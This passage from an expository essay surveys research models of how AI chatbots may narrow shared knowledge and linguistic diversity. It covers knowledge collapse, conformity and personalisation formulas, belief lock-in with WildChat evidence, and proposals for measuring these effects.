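Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the last 100 samples. People earn more if their sample brings this estimate closer to the true curve, much as an inventor earns money from a useful patent. Because they can't know in advance what a sample will be worth, they rely on the earnings from each source in earlier rounds.

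In the default version, the AI covers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which on an ordinary bell curve is about 55 per cent of the total. A new generation arrives every ten rounds. Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 if the AI cost as much as the full source, 0.22 if the AI was 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 if it was 50 per cent cheaper.

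Generations make a large difference because each new one takes existing public knowledge to be the full range of what there is to know. In the extreme case where everyone uses only the AI, cutting off everything beyond 0.75 standard deviations on a bell curve reduces the spread of ideas to about 42 per cent of what it was. The next generation takes the remaining ideas to be the full range, and a second cut reduces the spread to about 17 per cent of the original. Peterson found that without new generations, public knowledge loses some of its rare ideas but doesn't keep shrinking.

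The narrowing also creates an incentive to reverse it, because a sample that contains a rare idea is worth more once such ideas are missing from public knowledge. If people notice this quickly, they return to the full source and the collapse is much milder. If they revise their expectations slowly, public knowledge narrows more, although Peterson found that this is not too harmful as long as the discount isn't extreme.

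This protection probably works better for inventions than for culture. A chemist who finds a forgotten reaction in an old journal may profit from it, but few people earn anything by learning their grandmother's names for the local fields. People who have never heard those names also can't notice that they are missing.

The result also depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. When the AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean, or about 95 per cent of a bell curve, the effect is minimal. Nobody has measured what share of a community's stories or opinions a chatbot covers.

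Accurate AI could cause a similar problem. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that people who study a question for their own purposes also learn something of general use, which they share. Someone deciding how to invest her savings, for instance, learns about her own needs and about finance in general. If an AI gives her good personal advice, she studies less and has less to share. Each person is better off at first, but the common stock of knowledge shrinks. That stock eventually falls to zero if the AI is accurate enough and people readily cut back their efforts. Better ways of pooling what people know always help in this model.

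*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It also argues that the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge is becoming harder to believe. Acemoglu and colleagues show that some knowledge survives if AI can create general knowledge. But their assumption remains plausible for much local history. A model may be able to prove a new theorem, but it can't learn what villagers remember about a massacre unless one of them records it.

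Le's paper uses a simpler calculation to examine who would go on supplying fresh knowledge. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it yourself takes away 0.3, leaving 0.7. Asking a chatbot takes almost no effort, so it is the better choice as long as the chatbot is right more than 70 per cent of the time. But as people switch to the chatbot, fewer of them write down anything new, and the next chatbot is less accurate. The switching stops when accuracy falls to 70 per cent, which leaves people no better off than they would be without the chatbot. If 5 per cent of facts change per generation, keeping accuracy at that level requires about 12 per cent of the training text to come from people who found things out for themselves.

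Biologists know this result as Rogers' paradox, after a 1988 model of animals and people who copy one another. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reproduces it in simulations with an AI that learns from the population. In Le's version, people can avoid the paradox if checking answers takes little effort. With the effort of checking set at 0.05, the average benefit rises from 0.7 to about 0.93. People for whom research is unusually hard also gain from the chatbot, even without checking.

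These models assume that a question has one correct answer that people can look up. That is true of the date of a battle, but not of what the battle meant or of dialects, which aren't correct or incorrect.

### Linguistic monoculture

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, whose measure of between-writer diversity appeared earlier, also model how that diversity changes. Besides the current style p, which that measure compares, each writer has a preferred style r, and the AI has a style q. At every step, a writer's style changes as follows:

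p(next) = (1 − α) × p + α × [(1 − λ) × r + λ × q]

The expression in square brackets is the target the writer moves towards. The conformity parameter λ is the share of that target that comes from the AI. At λ = 0 writers keep their own preferences, and at λ = 1 they adopt the AI's style completely. The parameter α is the speed of change. If α is 0.2, writers cover a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. It affects how quickly they approach their final style, but not what that style is.

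Thejaswi and colleagues compare three mechanisms. In the first, everybody uses the same AI, which never changes. In the second, everybody uses the same AI, but developers keep retraining it on what users write. In the third, each user has a personalised AI that learns partly from that user and partly from everyone else.

Suppose that Group A begins 80 per cent of its requests with "please" and Group B, which prefers "kindly", only 20 per cent. Suppose also that λ is 0.5, so each group ends up halfway between its own preference and the AI's style. If the AI's rate of using "please" is fixed at 90 per cent, Group A ends at 85 per cent and Group B at 55 per cent.

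If developers retrain the AI equally on text from both groups, it settles at their average, 50 per cent, and the groups end at 65 and 35 per cent. But if Group B supplies only 10 per cent of the retraining text, the AI settles at 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 per cent.

| Mechanism | Group A uses "please" | Group B uses "please" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Fixed AI at 90% | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
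| Retrained equally on both groups | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Retrained, with 10% of the text from Group B | 77% | 47% | 30 points |

The gap halves in every case, because the reduction depends only on λ. But when Group B supplies little of the text, it moves 27 points while Group A moves 3. A measure of diversity based only on the gap would not show this imbalance, which is the main reason to call the change unjust. As a group's share of the text approaches zero, that group accounts for nearly all of the movement. Speakers of AAE supply far less than 10 per cent of most training sets.

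The example also shows that retraining on users' text doesn't necessarily make homogenisation worse. When λ is the same for everyone, retraining changes the point the groups move towards, but not how close they get to each other.

### Personalised assistants

Personalisation can preserve more of the gap. Thejaswi and colleagues use ρ for the share of an assistant's new training text that comes from its own user. The final gap is the original gap multiplied by (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ). With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, this factor is two thirds, so the 60-point gap shrinks to 40 points, rather than to 30 without personalisation. If Group B supplies 10 per cent of the common text, the groups end at 78 and 38 per cent. With ρ = 1, all of an assistant's new training text comes from its own user, and the groups stay at 80 and 20 per cent.

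In simulations with 100 writers and ten features of language, final diversity was about 0.057 with no personalisation and 0.171 with full personalisation. The improvement depends on users already having a style the assistant can learn. An eight-year-old who writes her first letters with an assistant has not yet developed much of a style, so she would mostly get the assistant's default.

### The price of monoculture

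Thejaswi and colleagues next ask how much people would conform if they could choose λ themselves. In their model, a writer benefits from being easy to read (b) and from standing out from others (θ), and loses by departing from her preferred style (c). She ignores that her distinctiveness also helps others stand out from her.

If all writers have the same values and b is more than twice θ, each will choose

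λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

but everyone would be better off with

λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

When b = 3, θ = 1 and c = 1, writers choose a conformity level λ of 2/3 and keep a third of their distinctiveness. The best λ for the group is 1/2, at which they would keep half. The "price of monoculture" is the diversity at the best level of conformity divided by the diversity at the level people choose. Diversity here depends on squared distances, so this ratio is (1/2 ÷ 1/3)², or 2.25. The group would have more than twice as much diversity if its members took one another into account.

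The price has no upper limit if people value standing out enough relative to what they lose by giving up their own style. If nobody cares about standing out, the price is 1 and conformity is useful standardisation. The model also implies that people who refuse to conform are worse off when others conform, because there is less variety around them to contrast with.

This describes poets or columnists better than it describes dialect speakers. Someone in Aberdeen who still says "dreich" benefits her neighbours by keeping a shared word in use, not by being different from them. When some of them drop the word, it becomes less useful to the others, who then have a reason to drop it too. Speakers would therefore probably still conform too much, but through a different mechanism from the one in the formula. The decline of Breton seems closer to this second mechanism, because each family that switched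 to French left the others with fewer people to talk to in Breton.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of a feedback loop to beliefs. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas becomes dominant and stays dominant while the alternatives fade. They worry especially about false beliefs that new evidence can no longer correct.

Suppose a user vaguely believes that a soldier founded her town. She mentions this to a chatbot, and developers train the next version on conversations like hers. When she asks that version who founded the town, it says a soldier did. She takes this as independent confirmation, although the claim came partly from her, and becomes more confident. Developers then train the version after that on her more confident statements.

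In the mathematical version, a number of users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The users keep making their own measurements but don't talk to one another. Whether the group finds the truth depends on this product:

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the echo grows faster than the new evidence, and the group settles on a false value. For 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in both directions is enough to push the product above 1.

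A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users doesn't necessarily cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each voice less weight as a crowd grows, and an AI may do the same. If it weights each user by one over the number of users, the number of users and the weight given to each cancel out. Lock-in then happens only if users' trust in the AI exceeds 1, which in this model means they trust its beliefs more than their own. Some people probably do, at least on subjects they know little about.

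Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions from Reddit on questions such as whether population decline is a good thing. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported back to them. Over 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four topics converged near one extreme rather than in the middle. This shows that the loop can produce convergence, but since one model played everyone, some of the agreement may come from that model's tendencies. The simulated people also never received new evidence.

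The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They used software to extract the concepts in users' messages and measure how varied they were, mainly for concepts about morality, politics or religion. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users. It rose among GPT-3.5 users, but fell for them too when the researchers included all subjects.

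The researchers then looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If new versions feed users' own ideas back to them, variety should start to fall faster at those dates. On the main measure, it did all three times. A separate analysis of the most active users gave weaker support. All six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

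Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. For example, a new version may attract different tasks. What people ask a chatbot about is also not the same as what they believe. The study does suggest a good test, in which companies could randomly give some users the new version later than others.

### Assumptions that decide the outcome

Thejaswi and colleagues assume that writers' preferences never change. This is reasonable for adults over a few years, but not for a society over a century, because children have to get their preferences from somewhere. Suppose that in the example with "please" and "kindly", each new generation takes the previous one's AI-influenced writing as its natural style. If Group B supplies 10 per cent of the retraining text, the results are:

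| Generation | Group A uses "please" | Group B uses "please" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| First | 77% | 47% | 30 points |
| Second | 75.5% | 60.5% | 15 points |
| Third | 74.75% | 67.25% | 7.5 points |

With fixed preferences, the gap halves once and then stays the same, whereas with inherited preferences it halves in every generation until almost nothing is left. If children instead learn "kindly" at home before they use an assistant, the original result holds. The long-run outcome therefore depends less on the AI than on whether families and friends keep passing on their own ways of speaking, as they do in German-speaking Switzerland.

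Most of these models also include only one AI. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the same training text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. Each group then learned from its own combined output for ten rounds. A single model did best at first, because it had more text to learn from. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. Mixing in 10 per cent of human text each round did not remove the advantage.

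Hodel and West measured how well their models predicted human text, which isn't the same as measuring variety. Their models also learned from separate texts, whereas commercial models learn from much the same web pages and give similar answers, so models from several companies may not be distinct in the same way.

None of the models in this section allows for new dialects or slang. In them, averaging two styles never produces a third, and words can be lost by chance but not added. In reality, the number of distinctive expressions in a community depends on both loss and invention. If a group loses 20 per cent of them per generation and invents 100 new ones, the total settles at 500. If AI doubles the rate of loss to 40 per cent, the total settles at 250, which would be a serious decline but not a collapse. AI could also reduce invention, which would lower the total further.

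The models also don't allow for a backlash. λ can't fall below zero, so writers may ignore the AI's style but never move away from it. Use of "delve" has fallen below its original level, which suggests that some people do move away. If λ were −0.2 in the example, the gap between the groups would grow from 60 points to 72. But people have to recognise a word as part of the AI's style to react against it, and few would recognise "please" that way.

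### What to measure

Researchers could measure most of the quantities that these models assume.

| Quantity | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Fresh human text in each dialect or language | Developers count documents of known human origin in every new training set |
| The range of ideas that an AI covers | Members of a community list their accounts of an event, and researchers check how many appear in typical answers |
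| How much cheaper AI is | Researchers time people who answer the same questions with and without it |
| Conformity (λ) and speed (α) | Researchers randomly give some writers an assistant and follow their style for several years |
| Personalisation (ρ) | Long-time users give their assistants the same request, and researchers compare the results |
| Trust | Researchers record how far users' beliefs move after an answer, and how far new versions move towards users' beliefs |
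| What children inherit | Linguists record the same children's speech at home and their unaided writing as they grow up |

Rough values exist for a few of these quantities. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, autocomplete cut writing time by about a third. That is within the range of discounts Peterson tried, although saving time on an essay isn't the same as saving time on research. *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) cites a study in which activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 16 per cent in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. This shows that some people stop contributing to shared knowledge when they can ask an AI, but programmers may have been unusually quick to switch.

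λ probably has no single value. Ghafouri predicts that people will accept more of an AI's output as a task gets harder, so the same person might conform in a legal letter and not at all in a message to her sister. Researchers also need to measure it separately for writing with and without the tool. Contractor and Reyes found no sign of ChatGPT's style in what students wrote unaided a week after a single session. If that remained true after years of use, children would still hear the older forms at home even while published text converged.
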